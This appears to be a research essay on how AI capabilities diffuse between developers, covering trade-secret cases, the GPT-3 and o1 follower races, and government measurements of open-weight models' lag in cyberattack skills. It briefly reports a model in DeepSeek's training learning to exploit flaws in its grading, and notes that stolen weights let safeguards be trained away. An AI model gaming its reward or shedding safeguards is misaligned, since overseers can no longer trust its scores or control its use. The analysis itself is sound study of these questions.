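In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that xAI employees who left for OpenAI had taken confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the suit in February 2026. On 15 June she dismissed an amended version "with prejudice", which means xAI can't file it again, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

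The amended suit was about a presentation that Xuechen Li, a senior xAI engineer, gave while OpenAI was recruiting Li. xAI claimed that its release of Grok 4 in July 2025 had led OpenAI to pursue Li, one of the people responsible for the model, because OpenAI wanted the secrets behind it. According to xAI, OpenAI knew that its next ChatGPT update couldn't compete on complex reasoning, and it was behind in reinforcement learning and other late-stage training methods that Li understood.

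Lin found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so. She considered it routine to ask candidates about their past work. OpenAI said that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI secrets. Li, whom xAI is suing separately, denies wrongdoing.

The ruling suggests that developers have considerable freedom to interview each other's staff, though it doesn't establish whether OpenAI learned anything useful from Li. Without handing over a document or knowingly revealing a secret, a candidate could mention that one general approach had worked well and another had been a waste of time. That could save the interviewer weeks of experiments, and the exchange wouldn't appear in any count of job changes if the candidate didn't move.

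### What Linwei Ding took from Google

The case of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding provides better evidence, because it went to trial. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Ding joined Google in 2019 and began copying files three years later, while a Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) identifies the company as Rongshu, which offered to make him chief technology officer. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to train large AI models.

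Ding took thousands of pages of documents. The government said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets about how Google designs specialised chips and connects them into supercomputers for training large models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. These documents described methods in far more detail than any public announcement would. Ding told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's system.

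In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence didn't show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

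On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026). In October the American government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

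Ding's copying does not seem to have led to any new capability. His lawyers, asking for a light sentence, cited the judge's earlier finding that he never used the documents to build a product and appeared incapable of getting his company off the ground, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). He had some time to try, since nearly two years passed between the first copying and his indictment in March 2024.

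Stolen documents can still do harm. Ding's new company lacked the chip designers, factories and money needed to copy a Google supercomputer. A large developer with experienced engineers could have done much more with the same files, just as Soviet physicists used stolen American bomb designs. Successful thieves may also be less likely to end up in court, since a capable company would have good reason to hide where its ideas came from.

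### Leaked announcements, code and weights

In March 2026, at least a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *Fortune* reported on a draft of the announcement. Rivals can learn from such a draft that a model exists and roughly how good its developer thinks it is. They are unlikely to have learned how to build one, because the final version described the model's abilities in far more detail than its training. The leak is therefore an example of the existence-proof effect.

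If rivals took the leaked draft seriously, the leak in March was what prompted them to act, one to five weeks before the official announcement on 7 April. An observer who counts from the announcement might then mistake work that began in response to the leak for work that was already under way.

Leaked training code would be much more useful to a rival than the program that connects a finished model to a user's files and tools. A rival could learn from that program how to get more out of an existing model, but not how the developer trained the model. The code and data for a training run would reveal the method, though the rival would still need the chips and the time to repeat the run.

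Stolen weights would let a rival skip the training. Whoever had them could run the model within days, given enough suitable chips, and could try to remove its safeguards by further training. The thief would have the capability but might not know how to develop the next one. Theft of weights is the only way a follower could catch up almost completely at once, and it could happen even if the leader had announced nothing.

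### Whether an announcement sets off poaching

An announcement gives rivals a reason to recruit the people behind it, but rivals may already have been trying to. Testing whether announcements lead to more moves between developers would require monthly figures from before and after several announcements, for the teams responsible and for similar teams whose work had stayed out of the news. If moves rose only among the teams responsible, the announcements would be the likely cause, whereas a rise in both groups would suggest a busier job market.

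The laser case shows that an announcement can greatly increase interest in the people with the skill. One of the inventors told Collins that he travelled 86,000 miles in the following year, and that invitations to lectures and conferences halted his development work throughout. The main British source of advice became less accessible because it received too many enquiries. So the news helped followers find the right people to ask but also slowed the leader, an effect that the race models leave out.

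The AI cases are less clear. xAI alleged that its release of Grok 4 had prompted OpenAI's interest in Li, but Judge Lin did not accept that OpenAI had pushed for secrets. Ding began copying files about six months before ChatGPT came out, so its release can't have prompted him to start. We can learn little from either case about ordinary hiring, in which nobody breaks the law.

Meta's drive to recruit researchers from rival AI developers in 2025 looks like a response to falling behind, but it is hard to say how much it helped. A company that makes AI a priority usually buys more chips and reorganises its teams while it is hiring, and its models could improve for any of these reasons. A better test than overall performance would be whether Meta's models improved most in the areas where the recruits had worked before. Even that would show only that the recruits were useful, not that a particular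 announcement had led Meta to hire them or how much later Meta would have reached the same level without them.

### How long a hire takes to affect a model

A researcher who changes employers has to leave the old job, learn the new employer's systems and test whether familiar methods work there. The new employer then has to use the results in a training run. The figures below are rough assumptions. They count time from the researcher's resignation, so they exclude recruiting.

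| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 2 weeks | 3 months |
| Learning the new code and systems | 1 month | 3 months |
| Small trial runs | 1 month | 3 months |
| Training run | 1 month | 4 months |
| Total | 3.5 months | 13 months |

In the fast case, the recruit knows something about the last stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, so the developer can apply it to a model it already has. In the slow case, the recruit has a long notice period and know-how that is useful only for training a new base model. Some of the steps could overlap, and testing before release would add time.

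If a researcher had resigned from Anthropic on the day it announced Mythos Preview, a rival's model could have benefited no earlier than late July 2026 in the fast case and May 2027 in the slow case. A rival that matched Mythos Preview before July therefore probably did so without help from anyone it hired in response to the announcement. By comparison, MiniMax switched much of its harvesting to a new Claude model in a day.

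Know-how can spread faster through conversation than through hiring. A former colleague or job candidate might tell a rival in an hour that a line of research is worth pursuing, and the rival could start experiments the next day. Most of the useful links between the laser laboratories were brief contacts of this sort. Such contacts are probably the most plausible way for personal know-how to speed up a follower soon after an announcement, but they leave few records.

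Recruits who joined a rival before the announcement could help it much sooner than those hired afterwards, because they have already learned its systems. Their contribution doesn't count as acceleration, because they were hired before the announcement. Regular hiring between developers is a shared cause of their progress, because it leaves them all with much of the same know-how.

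## Case studies: how rivals followed GPT-3 and o1

Every rival can read a published paper on the day it appears, months before a new recruit could contribute to a model. Two releases by the American developer OpenAI show what rivals can do with papers and hints. GPT-3, announced on 28 May 2020, was a language model trained on a far larger scale than most experts expected. o1, announced on 12 September 2024, was the first major model trained to reason at length before answering.

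Neither case exactly matches a model crossing a dangerous-capability threshold. Nobody had defined such a threshold when GPT-3 came out. o1 comes closer, because OpenAI rated it "medium" for help with chemical and biological weapons under its safety framework, the highest rating at which the company's policy allowed release. Rivals wanted both advances for ordinary commercial reasons, and they might pursue a purely dangerous skill less eagerly. But if Mythos Preview's attack skills came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, rivals had much the same reasons to follow.

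### Who matched GPT-3, and when

*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study Ben Cottier finished for Rethink Priorities in December 2022, covers GPT-3 and eight similar models. Cottier had to define "similar" in retrospect. His main test, described in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, is whether the developer used at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train the model, about a third of what GPT-3 took. This is a crude measure of ability because a developer can waste computing power.

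DeepMind, a British laboratory with the same parent company as Google, was the first to catch up with GPT-3. It finished training Gopher, a better model, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. Google's own researchers took about 18 months. Nobody openly shared a model about as good as GPT-3 until 23 months after the announcement, when Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers who applied for it. OPT-175B scored about 2% lower than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests.

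The seven-month lag is measured from GPT-3's announcement. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would make the true lag 14 months. Outsiders would have measured 19 months from the announcement, because DeepMind didn't publish Gopher until December 2021. In the summer of 2021, DeepMind looked more than a year behind OpenAI, although it already had the better model.

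The obstacles followers faced depended on their size. Cottier concludes that Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data, and lacked only the insight that scaling up language models would produce such predictable gains. For smaller groups, the main obstacle was the cost of computing power, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train such large models.

### How early GPT-3 came

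To judge how much GPT-3 sped up its rivals, Cottier first used three methods to estimate when experts would otherwise have expected a model of that scale. The estimates differed widely.

| Method | How early GPT-3 was | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training computation | 25 months | 30% |
| Upper edge of the same trend | 2 months | 50% |
| One researcher's opinion | 12 months | 20% |

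The first method extends the past trend in the computation used to train AI models until it reaches GPT-3's level. Cottier drew the trend line in five ways, which put GPT-3 between 9 and 75 months early, and took a weighted average. But the average model is a poor guide to when the largest one will appear. The second method allows for this by noting that models often used about ten times as much computation as the trend predicted. The trend reached a tenth of GPT-3's computation in late July 2020, only two months after the announcement. The third method relies on a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory. Together they give

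0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9 months

Cottier rounds this to 11 months, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. The central figure depends mostly on how one weighs the two trend methods, whose estimates are 23 months apart.

The interval is too narrow. Cottier gave each method a margin of 10 months either way, which was one standard deviation of the trend-line results, excluding the most extreme. One standard deviation normally covers about 68% of cases, not 90%. The combined interval also treats the three methods' errors as independent, although two of the methods use the same data. Cottier acknowledges the second problem and says the interval should probably be wider.

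### What the news was worth to DeepMind and Google

Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. DeepMind finished Gopher in December 2020, so by this estimate it would have finished around June 2021 without GPT-3, with a range of January 2021 to June 2022.

The most useful testimony comes from Geoffrey Irving, a senior author on the Gopher paper, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that DeepMind began scaling up language models soon after his move, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". So GPT-3 sped up work that DeepMind had started independently. Irving didn't say by how much, or whether the push came from the GPT-3 paper, the later publicity or what people had heard privately beforehand.

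Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising. Turc said Google had the resources to build something similar earlier, but might not have made it a priority. A researcher from a safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had probably led other developers to pursue similar models about a year earlier than they otherwise would have.

Cottier started from the 11-month estimate, lowered it to six months because of Turc's view and the growing interest in language models since 2018, and widened the interval to reflect "almost no knowledge" of what the two companies had planned. This is weak evidence because it rests on three people's recollections and Cottier's intuition, and it partly counts the same opinion twice. The researcher's "about a year" was a guess at how much GPT-3 had accelerated others. Cottier used it to estimate how early GPT-3 was, then used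 that estimate as the starting point for estimating the acceleration.

The dates offer some evidence that few rivals were close behind OpenAI when it published GPT-3 in May 2020. No other developer announced a comparable model for a year, although OpenAI and Meta each needed only about three months to develop theirs. If several rivals had been close behind, one would probably have announced a model sooner. But DeepMind had Gopher for a year before mentioning it publicly, so the lack of announcements doesn't prove that nobody else had a model.

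OpenAI deliberately made the GPT-3 paper dull and published it without its usual blog post. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their eventual peak for six weeks, then rose sharply in mid-July, when early users posted demonstrations of the model writing working software. Cottier ranks publicity first among the factors that helped followers. If that's right, part of the effect was what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because the paper had been public since May but many people took it seriously only after seeing the model write code.

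### Diffusion cascades

OpenAI didn't release GPT-3's weights or the software it used to train the model. Followers helped each other develop their own, through a process Cottier calls a *diffusion cascade*. One developer publishes a tool, a dataset, a smaller model or an account of its methods. The next developer uses it to build a model and publishes something in turn, so each follower has less to work out than the one before.

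The best example is Megatron-LM, software from the chip company NVIDIA for training a model across many chips at once. NVIDIA released it in September 2019 with a model based heavily on GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. In April 2021, NVIDIA and its collaborators published a paper on extending the method to thousands of chips by combining several ways of dividing up the work. Meta used Megatron-LM for OPT-175B, the Israeli company AI21 Labs used it for Jurassic-1-Jumbo, and an international collaboration used it for BLOOM, a counterpart to GPT-3 whose weights anyone could download. BLOOM came out a little under three years after Megatron-LM's first release.

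Cottier rates open-source tools as the most important part of a cascade, followed by published methods and then smaller models and datasets. OpenAI had published GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings that control a training run. Cottier estimates that having them saves a follower 8% of the computing cost of replicating a model. Having them also saved EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, about a month on GPT-NeoX-20B, a smaller model built while trying to match GPT-3. The lack of published training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks. These figures are all guesses with wide ranges, but the difference between the two groups is plausible because Meta had more engineers to write the missing code. The strongest rivals are the most likely to cross a dangerous threshold next, and they probably lose the least time when a leader withholds such details.

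Some of the progress in a cascade would have happened without the trigger event. NVIDIA released the first version of Megatron-LM eight months before GPT-3 was announced, and would presumably have kept improving it anyway. To that extent, the tool was a common cause that brought several developers closer to the same capability. GPT-3 contributed to the cascade only where it led people to publish something or to make earlier use of what others had published.

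### What OpenAI revealed about o1

By 2024 OpenAI was publishing much less about its methods. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, does not describe the model's size, training data or algorithm. It does say that OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This training taught o1 to break problems into steps, notice its own mistakes and try another approach when one failed.

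The most valuable hint may have been two graphs showing that o1's accuracy on AIME mathematics problems rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time on each question. A rival could infer that both were worth the extra computing power. The scores showed how much there was to gain. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved 9% of the 2024 problems in single attempts. The o1-preview model that customers could use solved 45%, and the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74%.

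OpenAI showed a few complete reasoning traces as examples but hid the rest from customers. It cited the user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison was frustrated that customers had to pay for reasoning tokens they couldn't see. In a talk posted three weeks later, also called *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI researchers again discussed reinforcement learning, sub-steps and error correction.

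Reuters had reported in July 2024 that OpenAI was working on the project, a reasoning technology code-named Strawberry. Some followers may therefore have begun to respond before the September announcement.

### The models that followed

| Date | Model | Developer | Days after o1-preview | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 0 | Access, with traces hidden |
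| 20 November 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 69 | Chat access, with visible traces |
| 28 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 77 | Weights |
| 19 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 98 | Trial access, with visible traces |
| 20 January 2025 | R1 | DeepSeek | 130 | Weights and a paper on the method |
| 20 January 2025 | Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot | 130 | A paper on the method |
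| 17 February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | 158 | Access, with traces partly hidden |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 165 | Access, with visible traces |

These models varied in ability. Alibaba's preview solved 50.0% of the same AIME problems, according to DeepSeek's figures, so it had passed o1-preview within 11 weeks but was far behind the full o1. R1 solved 79.8%, against 79.2% for the version of o1 that OpenAI released in December. DeepSeek had matched the full model in mathematics a little over four months after the first announcement. The true lag was longer, since OpenAI must have trained o1 some time before it announced the results.

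The companies in the table include most of the leading developers in the United States and China, and many of them may already have been working on the same idea. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, the introduction to a podcast interview with three of o1's makers, describes combining language models with reinforcement learning as a long-standing goal of many leading developers. An investment firm's description of a podcast isn't strong evidence, but DeepSeek's own publications support the same conclusion.

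### Had DeepSeek already started?

DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1, in a paper about a mathematics model. The algorithm, called GRPO, has the model attempt each question several times and compares the attempts with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used, and gets four right. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The developer doesn't need the second model that the usual algorithm used to predict how well an attempt would turn out.

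DeepSeek therefore didn't need OpenAI to tell it to use reinforcement learning. It is less clear whether DeepSeek had applied the algorithm to long reasoning before o1 launched in September 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* describes experiments on a small Alibaba mathematics model, released in August 2024, "prior to the launch" of o1. That could mean that DeepSeek ran the experiments before the launch, or only that Alibaba released the model before it. The stated purpose was to ensure that the model had not been trained on any reasoning traces, and only its release date matters for that. If DeepSeek ran the experiments before the launch, it already had a working version of its method. If not, the experiments show only that the method can work without o1's outputs.

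DeepSeek's other evidence suggests that it didn't need those outputs, though OpenAI accused it of taking them. R1's base model had a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, before o1 was released. DeepSeek admits that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but these can't have included o1's reasoning. From that base model, the company trained a version called R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, without examples of reasoning to imitate. R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. All this is DeepSeek's own account, and the company has an interest in saying it did the work itself.

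The announcement could still have helped DeepSeek persist. DeepSeek's early trials with two smaller models failed, and it got good results only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. OpenAI's graphs would have given DeepSeek good reason to try a bigger model instead of giving up. We don't know whether the early failures came before or after the September 2024 announcement, so this is only a plausible explanation.

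Published research may also have misled DeepSeek for a while. DeepSeek tried process reward models, which judge each step of an answer instead of just the result. OpenAI researchers, including Hunter Lightman, who later worked on o1, had published encouraging results with such models in 2023. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to check whether one was correct, and the model it was training learned to exploit flaws in the grading. DeepSeek instead used simple rules, checking mathematical answers against known solutions and running programs on test cases.

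R1's release date partly reflects DeepSeek's own schedule, because R1 needed the large V3 base model, which DeepSeek had released less than four weeks earlier. The reinforcement learning and fine-tuning that turned V3 into R1 were quick by comparison. On 512 chips, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero in about 198 hours and R1 in about 80 hours, less than 12 days in total. If V3 had been ready in October, R1 might have come out sooner, whatever OpenAI had announced.

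Most likely, DeepSeek was already working on reinforcement learning for mathematics, and o1 led it to spend more on long reasoning, and sooner. That resembles Irving's account of DeepMind and GPT-3. o1 may have sped DeepSeek up by a few months, but nothing DeepSeek has published rules out a figure close to zero.

Anthropic may have been even better prepared. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports a rumour that the company reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If so, Anthropic spent the remaining five months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release making a product, and the release date is a poor guide to how quickly it acquired the capability.

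### What the R1 paper gave away

DeepSeek published training details that OpenAI had withheld. Its paper names the base model and explains the algorithm, the rules for scoring answers and the order of the training stages. A longer version later in 2025 added the number of questions in each training step, the learning rate and the maximum length of an answer. It also put the cost at $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. That figure covers the final training runs and the creation of fine-tuning data, but not the base model or the failed experiments.

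Readers also learned that they could skip process reward models, avoid starting with a very small model, and expect performance to jump if they let the model write longer answers late in training. Journal articles often leave out failed approaches, and Collins's laser builders had to learn about them through visits and telephone calls. DeepSeek didn't publish its full training data, but it released R1's weights, so others could use the model to generate their own training data, as Guha and colleagues did.

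DeepSeek's publications showed newcomers how to train reasoning models, as Megatron-LM had done for large language models. After January 2025, a newcomer no longer had to guess how OpenAI had trained o1, because it could follow DeepSeek's recipe whether or not OpenAI had used the same one.

### Is copying easier than inventing?

Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' outputs (distillation). It doubts that such a developer would invent better methods than richer rivals, which can run more experiments and pay higher salaries. It thinks copying helps but can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage, and that distillation probably shrinks the gap several-fold without closing it.

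It seems clear that a team can copy a system from a rough description. In late 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and disclosed only the outline of its design. A small academic team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, in about seven months. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about half as much computation to train. The team published RoseTTAFold on the day DeepMind released the full method.

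The savings from copying are harder to show. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost OpenAI $12 million for GPT-3 and Meta $1.7 million for OPT-175B, about seven times less. But Meta used newer chips that could be up to six times as efficient and rented for a similar price. Better chips alone could have cut the cost to $2 million, so copying may explain little of the difference. Including experiments, Cottier's estimates are $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. These totals can't show whether copying reduced the number of experiments Meta needed, because Cottier assumed that both companies spent about the same multiple of the final run's cost on trial and error.

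Epoch AI gives three reasons to expect modest gains from copying. The first is that a copier must launch a new training run, which might take three months while the leader moves ahead. That is reasonable if the innovation requires a new base model, but it applies less well to o1, because DeepSeek could add long reasoning to a base model in under two weeks once it knew how.

Epoch AI also points out that leaders can copy followers, so exchanging ideas doesn't necessarily narrow the gap between them. This affects which developer is ahead much more than it affects when a follower crosses a fixed threshold. A follower that gets a method six months early reaches a dangerous capability sooner, even if the leader has also improved.

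The last argument is that copying can't have removed the need for experiments, because the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. This is the strongest of the three arguments, though some of those experiments may be attempts at something new.

R1 does not fit Epoch AI's overall conclusion well. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1 and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1. R1 matched o1 on AIME, at least, despite this estimated tenfold difference. Epoch AI allows that reasoning models may be an exception, and its guess for o1 assumes that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. R1's low cost also depended on DeepSeek's own inventions, including GRPO, so copying explains only part of it. The developers who followed GPT-3 and o1 seem to have gained more from learning which expensive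 approach was worth pursuing than from detailed instructions.

### What secrecy and delay bought

Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and that DeepMind could have published the Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both companies seem to have waited partly because they were concerned about spreading a powerful model. An OpenAI employee told the researcher Toby Shevlane that delaying GPT-3's paper was something the company could do for safety, though the delay was only a matter of months. The employee called the wait nerve-racking because a rival might have published first.

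If GPT-3's publication spurred DeepMind to build Gopher, a four-month delay in publishing could have held Gopher back by up to four months. OpenAI reduced that benefit by publishing its scaling laws paper in January 2020, while GPT-3 was still secret. The paper showed that language models improve predictably with more data, parameters and computation, which was the main insight behind GPT-3. A rival that took it seriously could have started then. No rival is known to have caught up before December, which suggests either that scaling curves were less persuasive than a working model or that the work took that long.

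Gopher's longer delay probably slowed rivals less. By the time DeepMind published, developers in South Korea, Israel, China and the United States had announced models of a similar scale. They had learned from GPT-3 and didn't need to know about Gopher. Cottier still thinks the delay significantly slowed the spread of such models, because the Gopher paper contained new lessons about training them, but didn't estimate by how much.

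OpenAI announced o1's results at once but hid the method. That kept the method out of public view for 130 days, until DeepSeek published its own. Hiding the reasoning traces may have slowed followers that wanted to train on them, but DeepSeek's experiment with R1-Zero suggests that a capable follower could succeed without them. Keeping o1 entirely secret would have protected more information, but OpenAI could not then have sold it as a product.

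Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers would publish less, and they have. The models in Cottier's case studies all have published details of their architecture, settings and training process, but OpenAI withheld the size, hardware and training data of GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview is similarly vague. Detailed papers now come mostly from developers that are behind, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi, which can win users and attention by publishing. Epoch AI notes that Baidu, a Chinese company that had favoured closed models, released an open-weight one after R1 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. It also notes that Alibaba keeps its best models closed, so this source of published methods could shrink too.

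A leader can therefore keep a method secret only until some follower works out a version of it and publishes. With Mythos Preview, that follower might not even see publishing as risky. If attack skills come from better general training, a paper on how to train a better coding model could spread them without mentioning cyberattacks.

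## Measured gaps between leaders and followers, before and after Mythos Preview

DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics a little over four months after OpenAI announced it. Government testers have measured lags in cyberattack capability more carefully, by giving the same exercises to models from different developers. In July 2026 the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose weights the developers keep private. By the end of September, Anthropic had said that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived.

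These measurements show how soon followers caught up, but not how much longer they would have taken without the announcement. One rival model came out too soon after Mythos Preview for the announcement to have caused it. Others came out late enough that the announcement might have helped their developers.

### How AISI measured the gap

AISI published its first estimate in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for closed models that had performed about as well. The lag is the time between the release of each open-weight model and that of its closed match.

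The main test was a set of 70 short tasks, including reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. AISI judged 18 of them suitable for a technical person with little security experience, and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

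AISI also ran both models on simulated networks called cyber ranges, including "The Last Ones", the 32-step corporate attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. That put it level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at cyberattacks even when new. V4-Pro's lag on this range was therefore more than seven months, outside AISI's headline figure.

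The newsletter Import AI (2026), by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, takes the larger gap on the ranges as a sign that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores on short tasks suggest. AISI is more cautious because it has only a few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the knowledge to carry out the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

AISI had found lags of six to ten months in unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap therefore seems to have narrowed by two or three months. It may be slightly narrower still, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

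But all the closed models that GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched came out before Mythos Preview. The lag of four to seven months measures how old a closed model was when an open one matched it. It doesn't show how long open models will take to match the newest closed model, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether they would repeat the jump of April 2026.

### Kimi K3 and the choice of milestone

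AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 a few days after its release in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results.

The testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model gets credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the flaw to running code of its own choosing on the target. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the last stage, while the most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the comparison includes capabilities that ordinary customers can't get from those models.

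On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best models.

K3's lag depends on which of these results is the milestone. Mythos Preview first completed the range in April, and K3 did so about three months later, in July. But Mythos Preview could already take over fully patched programs in April, and K3 still couldn't use any of the V8 flaws to run its own code in July, so by that standard K3 had not caught up. According to The Decoder, this weakness fits the claim that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers.

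One completion in ten attempts is also an unreliable milestone. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts on average has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If testers treat the first success as reaching the milestone, a follower can appear to catch up earlier simply because they gave it more attempts.

### Why the estimates disagree

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks and found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. For general ability, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

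CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models across several fields. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent figures, which show how many days open-weight models took to reach proprietary models' earlier scores.

| Source | Model | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
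| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Several fields | About 8 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | General index | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General scores | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General scores | 177 days |

Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models are further behind in cyber skills than in general, while AISI's and CAISI's figures for DeepSeek suggest the opposite. Using different tests can easily produce this kind of contradiction. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, just ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%, but only 54.4% on ExploitBench, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. CyberGym gives a model a description of a known flaw in a program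 and asks it to crash the program. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have reached the practical ceiling of that test, in which case similar scores reveal little about which model is ahead.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, that using one set of benchmarks for several years is a mistake, because every benchmark suits the models of its own period. On an old test, a follower will seem to close the gap once the leader has no points left to gain. AISI had to compromise by using 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare new models with old ones.

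The starting date also matters, as Barry's estimate shows. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and the best closed models six to seven months before that were those of January and February, which predate Mythos Preview. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the same finding on 23 October as a comparison between "today's best" open-weight model and closed models from six to seven months ago. Six to seven months before that date is late March or April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 had therefore roughly matched Mythos Preview only if the gap is counted from October.

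AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could run the cheaper models for much longer, which would shorten the lag if they kept making progress. However, extra tokens may not help a model that has stalled at step 11.

All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, because anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards. The estimates are useful for predicting misuse, but less useful for studying how know-how spreads between developers, because the nearest followers of a leading American company are usually other American companies with closed models.

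### GPT-5.5 came too soon

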